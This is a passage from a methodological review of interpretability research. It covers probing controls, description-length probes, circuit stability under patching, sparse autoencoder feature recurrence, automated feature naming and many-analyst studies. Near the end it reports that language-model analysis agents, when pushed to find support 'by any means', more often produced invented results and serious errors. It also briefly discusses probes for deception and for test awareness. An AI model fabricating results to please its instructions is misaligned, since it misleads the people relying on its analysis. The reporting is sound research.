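Pimentel and colleagues are right about the amount of information, but analysts rarely want to know the amount. The network contributes by putting information into a form that later layers can easily use, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a formal definition of "ease of extraction". A simple probe suits a claim that a property is easy to extract. But a bank that wants to show that a network's activations contain no trace of an applicant's sex needs the strongest probe available, because a weak one could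 miss it.

A probe's score on a control task, which uses random labels, depends on more than the probe's capacity. Pretrained activations contain each word's identity, which also helps the probe fit those labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on random labels, although another comparison in the paper suggested that it was the most selective.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses random labels for words as a control. Other researchers adapt the control to the shortcuts available in their data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control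 therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction directly. They imagine a sender who transmits the labels to someone who already has the activations, and count the bits required. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. In their online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both sides retrain the probe after each block:

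L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K the number of classes and pᵢ the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels to encode. The first 100 take one bit each. A probe trained on them reduces the next 300 to 0.5 bits each, and a retrained probe reduces the last 600 to 0.2 bits each, so the total is 100 + 150 + 120 = 370 bits. If each word is instead assigned a random label, the probe needs more examples before it predicts well. If the later blocks then take 0.95 and 0.6 bits per label, the total is 745 bits, even if a probe trained on all 1,000 labels is equally accurate in both cases.

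For ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher on random labels than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random labels had a description length of 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings, while ranking them by description length never did. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's upper two layers also changed with the random seed, from 97.48% against 97.31% with one seed to 97.38% against 97.48% with another, while their description lengths remained clearly different.

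The analyst still has to choose the blocks, the classifier and its training procedure, so description lengths from two papers are comparable only if these choices match. A short description also doesn't rule out a shortcut, because labels that follow from text length have short descriptions too.

### The scoring set

In the 400 items Noël used, the testing examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment examples are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. A direction that responds to the multiple-choice format could therefore score well without any connection to awareness of testing.

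To find out how well a meaningless direction would do, Noël took the 204 pairs of contrast prompts that Manek had released and gave each pair's difference a random sign:

d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ equal to +1 or −1.

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two prompts in pair i. The random signs remove the consistent contrast but keep the same activations and the same search over layers. These content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores across four models and two prompt formats. One model scored two standard deviations above its control in the first format, and two others did in the second. The released code doesn't record which format produced the published scores.

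The result from Chaudhary and colleagues held up better under reanalysis. They had reported that the score rises with model size across 15 models, with a correlation of 0.60. After Noël subtracted the part of each score expected from picking the best of many layers, the correlation was still 0.56. The finding hasn't been checked against the content-free control, which is a harder test, because that would have required their contrast prompts and runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters.

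A probe can also beat its controls on one data set and fail on another. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained five kinds of probe on seven models to grade 6,049 essays by language learners. They scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones.

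| Test essays | Average of all probes | Margin over a baseline using text, sentence and word length |
|---|---|---|
| From the same nine collections as the training essays | 0.587 | 0.141 |
| From a collection left out of training | 0.379 | 0.043 |

One possible reason is that a probe can rule out several levels by recognising the language or the collection, without judging the writing. Of the 806 Italian essays, 804 are at the three lowest levels, while only one of the 488 essays in one of the English collections is below the third level. Part of the fall in kappa may also come from the narrower range of levels within a single collection, which would lower the baseline's score too. The probe's margin over the baseline is therefore the fairer comparison, and about 70% of that margin disappeared.

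More varied training data can sometimes fix a probe that fails to transfer. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and detection seemed to get worse with model size. After Kumar added varied writing styles to the training data, the average AUROC on unseen styles was about 0.98 for both the 4-billion and the 27-billion model, so the apparent trend came from the narrow training set. The study covers only one model family, and a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of deception.

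### Variation across seeds

Retraining a probe on the same data usually changes its score very little. *SpanUQ* (2026) retrained probes for a model's uncertainty with five random seeds, and the standard deviation of AUROC was at most 0.017. A penalised logistic regression has a single best solution, so its starting weights don't affect the result if training converges.

In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the seed also determined which examples went into the training and test sets. The standard deviation across seeds was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models, but it rose to about 0.20 for two models when the probes were tested on a different data set. Stability across seeds on one data set is therefore weak evidence that a probe will transfer to another. In the repeated runs of *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), one seed likewise set both the data split and the probe's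 starting weights, so the reported spread combines the effects of both.

As with Mahale's circuits, probes can have equal accuracy but make different predictions. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tests probes under changes in numerical precision and batch size, and for this reason it treats the change in accuracy as only a lower bound on how many predictions changed.

Retraining the network itself is a harder test. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Description-length probes for seven linguistic tasks gave similar results across seeds, but the models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5. Because the researchers fitted new probes to each network, the probe results show that the linguistic properties were about equally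 easy to read in each, but not that a probe from one network would work on another.

### Whether the network uses the information

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared probes with model behaviour on the same sentences. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one who leaves, although Mary is the name nearer to "leave". On questions about such sentences, a small Qwen3 model chose the right name in 25% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. A linear probe recovered the right name in 90% of cases, so the activations contained information that the model apparently didn't use when it answered.

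There were only 24 sentences of this type, and the probe's score is the best over many layers and combinations of tokens. If 100 unrelated probes guessed on 24 sentences, the best would typically get about 18 right, or 75%, so picking the best probe probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A probe might also learn the rule on its own by recognising "promised". An analyst can test for this by leaving whole verbs out of the training data, as Lu and colleagues did in a further check.

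Yetman proposes that an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the network can use that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A probe's accuracy tests only the first condition, and testing the last requires an intervention such as activation patching.

### Checklist for comparing probes

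1. Define the property by its labels, and include examples in which likely alternatives, such as the model's own answer or the question format, disagree with it.
2. Cross several prompts on each side of the contrast, use about ten pairs or more, and report the score for every pair.
3. Publish the exact prompts and code, including the rules for choosing layers and combining tokens.
4. Name the kind of probe and its penalty. If the direction will also steer the model, report its cosine with the difference of means.
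5. Put a control with random labels or signs through the same search over layers, and train a classifier on surface features alone.
6. Test on at least one data set from another source, and report the baseline's score beside the probe's.
7. Repeat with several seeds and state whether they change the data split, the probe or the network.
8. Describe the property as "decodable" unless an intervention shows that the network uses it.

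## Circuits, learned features and the names given to them

To learn how a network produces an output, and not only what its activations contain, researchers intervene on its parts and assemble the important ones into a circuit. The parts may be built into the network, such as attention heads, which move information between words. They may also be features that a second network learns and someone then has to interpret and name.

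### From a patched activation to a circuit

The sentence about Anna, Tom and the coat is an example of indirect object identification, the task that circuit researchers have studied most. To find a circuit for it, a researcher makes five choices:

1. The corrupted prompt, which may swap the names or add random noise to the input.
2. The value that replaces the original activation. Activation patching takes it from the corrupted prompt, while other forms of ablation use zero or an average over many prompts.
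3. Whether to calculate each connection's effect exactly or estimate it from gradients.
4. How to combine the scores from different prompts, for example by their mean or median.
5. The threshold that a connection's score must reach to enter the circuit.

The exact effect of a connection e is the score S(e, x, x′) from the first section, the output with e's activation taken from the corrupted prompt x′ minus the output on the original prompt x. Méloux and colleagues count two runs of the network for every connection and prompt. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that still serves as the standard test case, has 32,491 connections at the level of detail they used, so 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs. Most researchers therefore use edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the activation M_e by the gradient of the output f:

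S(e, x, x′) ≈ (M_e(x′) − M_e(x)) · ∂f/∂M_e, with the gradient measured on the original prompt.

One gradient calculation per prompt covers every connection. Many papers reverse the sign because they measure the effect of restoring the original activation.

The approximation is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the output equals the activation but is capped at 2, and the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

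| Method | Gradient used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | none | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0, at the original activation | 0 |
| Average of the gradients at both ends | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Integrated gradients along the whole path | 0.67 | −2 |

At an activation of 3, the output is already at its ceiling, so a small change has no effect and edge attribution patching misses the connection completely. Integrated gradients give the right answer here, but in a large network many activations change together along the path, so the result is again an approximation.

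### Why a threshold magnifies small differences

Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small on two tasks, indirect object identification and completing a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was typically about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

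Averaging over 100 prompts would make the scores fairly precise despite this variation, with a standard error of about 5% of the mean for the exact effects and 10% or more for the estimates. It wouldn't remove a systematic error such as the missed connection above. The circuit can change a lot even when the scores are fairly precise, because a threshold turns each score into a decision to include or exclude.

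Suppose five connections have a score of 1, twenty have scores very close to 0.1, and the researcher keeps the top ten. The five strong connections are always included, and the other five places go to whichever of the twenty score highest. A shift of 0.01 is enough to change which ones those are. Two circuits chosen this way share about six connections on average, with an average Jaccard index of 0.46, although no score has changed noticeably. If the twenty scores really are equal, using more prompts won't determine which five belong in the circuit.

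Rules about connectedness can magnify the differences further. Many methods keep only connections that lie on a path from input to output. If the last connection in a chain of three falls just below the threshold, the other two are removed too.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

To measure the combined effect, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and ran edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on each sample to find a circuit. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of these circuits.

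| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Later year | not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The overall average is 0.561. The perfect score in the bottom row is less impressive because that circuit has only one connection, and without it the average falls to 0.50. All these values are far above chance, which is close to zero for small circuits in a network with tens of thousands of connections. But two Llama circuits for indirect object identification typically share only about half of their connections.

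Circuits from freshly generated data sets and from paraphrased prompts agreed better, with averages of 0.790 and 0.799. The paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement, but on the five model–task combinations that all three tests cover, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new data sets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable under changes of wording than the individual connections are under resampling. The data may also differ in other ways. For Llama 3.2 1B on indirect object identification, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full network on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from the new data sets.

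As a tentative standard, they suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index reaches 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only the circuit with one connection passes, so any report of the index should include the circuit's size.

### Circuits from changed settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method. For each model and task, they compared every circuit with a median circuit, roughly the typical result across the settings. For indirect object identification in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the median circuit had six connections. The number of shared connections below follows from the circuit sizes and the published index.

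| Estimator, averaging and replacement value | Connections | Shared with the median circuit | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, sum, corrupted prompt | 3 | 2 | 0.286 |
| Integrated gradients over activations, sum, corrupted prompt | 12 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, median, corrupted prompt | 6 | 6 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, sum, corrupted prompt | 7 | 2 | 0.182 |
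| Integrated gradients over inputs, sum, average activation | 7 | 2 | 0.182 |
| Gradients at both ends, sum, corrupted prompt | 9 | 1 | 0.071 |

An index of 0.071 therefore means that the two circuits shared only one connection. None of these circuits was a good model of the network, since each disagreed with it on roughly 70% of prompts. The table shows how much poor circuits can differ, and better ones might agree more.

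Other models have still lower values, but some of these only reflect differences in circuit size. In the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, one setting returned a circuit of 448 connections, which had an index of 0.016 with a median circuit of seven. The index would have this value if the larger circuit contained all seven connections. The settings stopped at different points, but the index alone makes it look as if they had found unrelated mechanisms.

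When the researchers varied several settings at once on the later-year task in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 connections. Ninety-four connections appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most frequent one appeared in 92%. The circuits therefore all draw on the same 1.4% of the network's connections and differ mainly in which of those they include. A table of how often each connection appears shows this much better than any single circuit. The study covers three small models, three simple language tasks and one family of estimators, but the same difficulty arises with any method that averages scores and applies a cut-off.

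### Scoring the same circuit in different ways

Even with a fixed circuit, the result of testing it depends on the analyst's choices. A circuit's faithfulness is the degree to which it reproduces the full network's behaviour when the researcher ablates everything outside it. For indirect object identification, researchers usually calculate

faithfulness = 100% × (circuit's preference for the correct name) / (full network's preference for it).

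Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small by hand and reported a faithfulness of 87% in 2023. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways. The score rose considerably when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components. It fell when they took replacement values from single corrupted prompts instead of an average, and when they ablated at every word position instead of only those outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit gave the correct name a larger advantage than the full network did.

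The score also depended on whether the analyst averaged before or after dividing the circuit's preference by the full network's. Suppose the full network's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The percentages become enormous when the full network hardly prefers either name, and some prompts in the study had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The ratio of averages is the safer summary, but the analyst should also report the spread, because the circuit matched the network well on average but poorly on many individual prompts.

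Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They also show that whether a connection is needed can depend on the value used to replace its activation. Their example is a small network that a program called Tracr built from a known algorithm, so the researcher knows exactly what each part does. The network calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x, and one of its connections carries only each character's position. Position is the same in every input of a given length, so replacing the activation with one from another such input changes nothing, and the connection counts as unnecessary. Replacing it with zero removes the position information and breaks the network, so the same connection counts as necessary.

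An earlier study tested three discovery algorithms on this network by patching but judged them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, so all three appeared to fail. They were perfect when judged against the circuit that patching requires. The choice of replacement value therefore affects which question the analyst is asking. For indirect object identification, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only explain the choice between the names. The order of averaging doesn't change the question in this way, and an analyst should fix it in advance.

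### A consensus over pruning thresholds

Parekh's CIRCUS method starts with a graph of learned features for a single prompt, prunes it under different settings, and records how often each connection survives. Each setting has one threshold for features and one for connections. A feature threshold of 0.6 keeps the most influential features that together account for 60% of the influence, so a higher threshold keeps more features. Connections that survive every setting form the consensus circuit. Those that survive at least half of the settings, but not all, count as contingent, and Parekh treats the rest as noise.

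As the second section explained, the consensus of nested settings is the circuit from the strictest one. Parekh's three nested settings had thresholds of (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99), so the first is the strictest. The paper states this correctly in its methods section but mistakenly equates the consensus with the loosest setting in its results section. Crossed settings, such as (0.6, 0.99) and (0.9, 0.95), can produce a new circuit. For example, if one setting keeps a, b and c and the other keeps a, c and d, their consensus is a and c.

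With nine crossed settings, the consensus circuits retained 81% of the influence in Gemma 2 2B and 89% in Llama 3.2 1B, although Parekh describes them as about 40 times smaller than the union of all settings. The paper defines retained influence as a circuit's share of the total weight of all connections, which is hard to reconcile with some of the results. A random fortieth of the union should retain only about a fortieth of its weight, yet the consensus beat random circuits of the same size on only 37 of 50 Gemma prompts. In another analysis, the consensus retained 78% of the influence and the contingent connections carried 45%, which add up to more than 100%.

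The patching check is better evidence. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus circuit's features with activations from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer.

| Features patched | Average shift |
|---|---|
| All features in any setting's circuit | 34.2 |
| Consensus circuit | 19.4 |
| Random features, same number | 6.8 |
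| Features with matched influence, same number | 1.6 |

The features in the consensus circuit clearly affect the output. But the check patches features, while the method scores connections. It also doesn't show that taking a consensus helped, because the table doesn't include a single well-chosen setting for comparison. In a separate comparison, the best single setting for each prompt retained more influence than the consensus on 44 of 50 Gemma prompts, though an analyst wouldn't know beforehand which setting was best.

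A connection's frequency also largely reflects its strength, because the thresholds remove connections with little influence. Comparing frequencies takes little compute and helps find connections that depend on the pruning threshold. It can't show whether a connection depends on the corrupted prompt, the estimator or the learned features, because these stay the same in every setting.

### Whether learned features recur

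A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe another network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. It first calculates how active each feature is and then rebuilds the activation:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one, z the list of feature activities, and σ a function that sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training makes ĥ resemble h while keeping few features active. A common version, TopK, keeps only the k most active features for each word.

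In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two dictionaries so that the average cosine between partners was as high as possible, because the numbering of the features is arbitrary. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with both cosines at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 45 degrees). This threshold is well above chance, since in a space of 768 dimensions the best match among 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

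Two feature dictionaries were trained for each model on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, they shared 30%. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

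In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature recurs. They call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%.

| Type of autoencoder | Active features per word | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
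|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU dictionary is the most stable and rebuilds the activations least accurately. However, a more stable dictionary isn't always less accurate. The dictionaries in the lower JumpReLU and TopK rows explain the same share of the variance, but the TopK dictionary has three times as many unstable features.

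In the main TopK setting, a feature recurred in another dictionary about 75% of the time, compared with 30% and 42% in the earlier study. The studies used different networks, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder weights, which is a looser test. An analyst therefore has to measure the recurrence rate for the dictionary in use rather than quote a general one. More training didn't eliminate the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion words and word fragments.

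Unstable features matter less to the network's output. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the rebuilt activations in one run and unstable features in another. Unstable features are active less often, so the team removed four times as many of them. Removing them still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and next-word prediction.

The unstable features rarely recur individually, but together they span much the same region of the activation space in every dictionary, so they aren't simply noise. Suppose one dictionary has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional region, and another has a feature that points equally along all three. That feature lies entirely in the same region, but its cosine with each axis is 0.58, so it matches none of them. In a simulation with 100 known features, the 80 that pointed in unrelated directions recurred almost perfectly,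 while the 20 that shared a single plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Sharing a low-dimensional region can therefore make features unstable, but the simulation doesn't show that this explains all the unstable features in GPT-2.

An analyst's claim about the region can hold across dictionaries even when a claim about one feature in it doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several dictionaries, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained a new dictionary starting from them. The new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and was more stable, but the method requires training several dictionaries first.

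### Dictionaries for networks that learned nothing

Features come with a number and a direction but no description, so researchers usually have a language model name each one by writing a short description based on passages in which the feature is active. A second language model then tests the description. In detection scoring, it uses the description to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. In fuzzing, it uses the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

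Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Random weights led to lower scores in the smallest models, but in the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, they also fed the network a new random vector for every word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

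The control suggests that the random networks did well because they still give the same word similar activations each time. A dictionary can therefore learn a feature for a single word, and a description such as "the word *river*" is accurate. The score correctly measures whether the description predicts the feature, but not whether the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues found that features of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, especially in later layers, so they recommend reporting a measure of this range alongside the scores.

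Recurrence across seeds separates trained networks from random ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random GPT-2, most of the features became unstable, while many of their descriptions still scored well. Features of a trained network can also have excellent descriptions and fail to recur. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, against an average of 0.72, but its closest match in a second dictionary had a similarity of 0.10. An analyst who trained only that second dictionary would not have found this feature.

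### How the examples shape a name

Researchers knew about the effect of the example texts before sparse autoencoders became popular. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 in BERT's last layer. Those from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels showed characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Each collection suggests a clear but different name for the unit.

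The researchers then examined 25 units in the same way, marking sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, but also in 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% for randomly chosen sentences. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across four collections. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top-ranked sentences in almost any direction come from a few clusters and resemble each other. A pattern among the top ten is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction for anything. Features from a sparse autoencoder might be easier to name than these units, but an analyst who reads only their top examples runs the same risk of naming a pattern that the network doesn't use.

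Later scoring methods reduce the risk by including weaker examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores for descriptions tested on randomly chosen text than for those tested on a mixture of top and random examples, although the learned features still beat the alternatives.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured several of these choices together. They took about 250 features each from Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B and varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the language model that writes the description, and the wording of a finished description. For each choice they calculated the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

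ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

A value near 1 means that the same features score well on every run, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score on one run poorly predicts its score on another. In a third kind of test, simulation, a language model predicts how active the feature is on each word.

| What changes | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
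|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description hardly matters for these two tests, and changing the model that writes it matters moderately. Drawing new examples from the same collection has a much larger effect, though it should make no difference beyond sampling error. The ten best features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as two random lists would. This instability isn't visible in average scores, and Pythia's average detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four collections.

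A low ICC can also arise if all features are about equally easy to describe, because there is then little lasting difference between them to measure. The rankings would then be meaningless, but each description could still be correct. Differences in content can also lower the ICC across text collections, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. This is a much less plausible explanation for the disagreement in scores between two general collections of web text.

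The descriptions stayed similar by automatic measures while their scores changed, so van der Ben and colleagues warn against using similarity as a check. In Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%, which is a serious problem for comparisons between studies. If a paper reports a better score for a new autoencoder on one draw of examples, the improvement may come from the draw.

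### Who writes the name, and from what

Most feature names in public collections were written by whichever language model the site used at the time. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compares its own descriptions with those on the website Neuronpedia, where GPT-4o-mini is the default writer but some features also have descriptions by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. It scores descriptions by how well they predict the inputs that activate a feature and how well they predict the feature's effect on the output. These two criteria can favor different names. For example, a feature that is active on opening quotation marks may make the network more likely to produce informal words, so "quotation marks" would describe its inputs and "informal speech" its effect.

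Other methods change the information used to write a description. *SAGE* (2025) criticises descriptions written in a single pass because they are not tested and often miss features that respond to several patterns. Its program proposes several explanations, tests them on the network and revises them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses no example texts and instead trains a language model to write a description directly from the feature's direction. This removes the random draw of examples when a feature is named, but the training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, so earlier draws may still influence the result. The evaluation also measures agreement with such descriptions, so a method can score well by repeating their mistakes.

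The wording of a feature's name may help predict whether the feature will recur. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features by their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. Descriptions are therefore a useful first filter for an analyst who has only one dictionary, though these results come from one layer of GPT-2.

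Before relying on a name, an analyst can derive it from one set of examples and test it on another, including weak activations and text from a different collection. If the name fails on the new collection, the analyst can keep it and state where it applies. For example, "questions about the meaning of songs" fairly describes the Quora sentences that most activate BERT's unit 221.

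## Whether different analysts reach the same conclusion

In most of the studies so far, one researcher or team chose a grid of settings and a computer ran them. The grid covers only the choices its designer thought of, and it usually gives every combination equal weight. It therefore exaggerates the disagreement among independent analysts if they mostly keep the software's default settings, and understates that disagreement if they do things the designer never considered. For this reason, researchers also run many-analyst studies, in which several people or teams answer one question with the same data.

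### Human analysts

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. By the flip-rate formula, two teams drawn at random would give different verdicts 44% of the time.

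The teams disagreed less than this suggests. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* reports that no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Two teams with the same estimate can also reach different conclusions if their standard errors differ. As Rohrer and colleagues warned, some teams were apparently answering a different question.

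Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*. They gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams gave separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which brought the total to 89. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these conclusions, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable with these data in 12. The flip rate is 55%, and the maximum with three possible conclusions is about 67%.

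The researchers then tried to trace the differences to the teams' choices. They identified 166 decisions in the teams' 1,261 models and analysed the 107 that at least three teams had made. These decisions, together with the teams' expertise and prior beliefs, explained 4.8% of the variance in the estimates. In a simulated grid of 2,304 models, 23 decisions explained about 16%. The real teams evidently varied in ways that the grid didn't capture. Part of the unexplained variance may also come from combinations of decisions, like the threshold and column order that together reversed an arrow in the invented health survey. With 87 team-level cases, the researchers could test only a few such combinations at a time.

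Critics pointed out that the estimated effects were consistently small, and Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) accept in *Reply to Mathur et al* that they should have paid more attention to this. Two teams with nearly the same tiny estimate could report opposite conclusions because one estimate was significant and the other was not. The share of significant results in a team's models was by far the best predictor of its conclusion.

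Researchers disagree about whether the teams' politics affected their results. The 2022 study found no clear link between prior beliefs and results. Borjas and Breznau reported in 2026 that researchers who favoured immigration were more likely to find positive effects of it. Auspurg and Brüderl reply that this result isn't robust, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*.

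Each of the two many-analyst studies covered a single question, and organisers may prefer questions on which they expect disagreement. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) avoids this problem by using a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently re-examined one claim from each study, producing 504 reanalyses. Of these, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

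In 34 of the 100 studies, all the reanalysts upheld the original claim. If each reanalyst had a 74% chance of upholding any claim, five would all have upheld it only 22% of the time, so some claims were evidently more robust than others. Nearly half of the claims from experiments were upheld by every reanalyst, compared with less than a third of those from observational data. This difference is relevant to causal graphs, which analysts usually learn from observational data. Neither a larger sample nor more statistical expertise brought the reanalysts' estimates closer to the original.

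### AI analysts

Studies with dozens of teams take months or years to organise. Bertran and colleagues replaced the people with programs built on language models. Each program cleaned the data, chose a statistical model and wrote a report without supervision. The researchers tested every combination of three data sets, four language models and five versions of the instructions. The data sets were the red-card data, an experiment on whether AI help slows programmers down, and the American election surveys used for the specification curve in the second section.

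One version of the instructions was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible, and one called it plausible. The other two told the program to search for supporting results, and the stronger of these made finding them by any means the program's main goal.

Bertran and colleagues don't give an overall reversal rate, but they compare how often runs of each version found the hypothesis supported. Between the sceptical version and the one that pushed hardest for support, this rate differed by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming experiment. Two runs, one from each version, would therefore disagree at least 34% of the time on the surveys and at least 66% on the experiment. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect. Different language models given the same instructions also diverged considerably on the red cards and the programming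 experiment.

A separate program, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked all 4,946 runs for invented results, the wrong target quantity and other serious errors. It passed 3,303 (67%).

| Instructions | Share of runs rejected |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis implausible | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Hypothesis plausible | 22% |
| Search for support | 53% |
| Search for support by any means | 57% |

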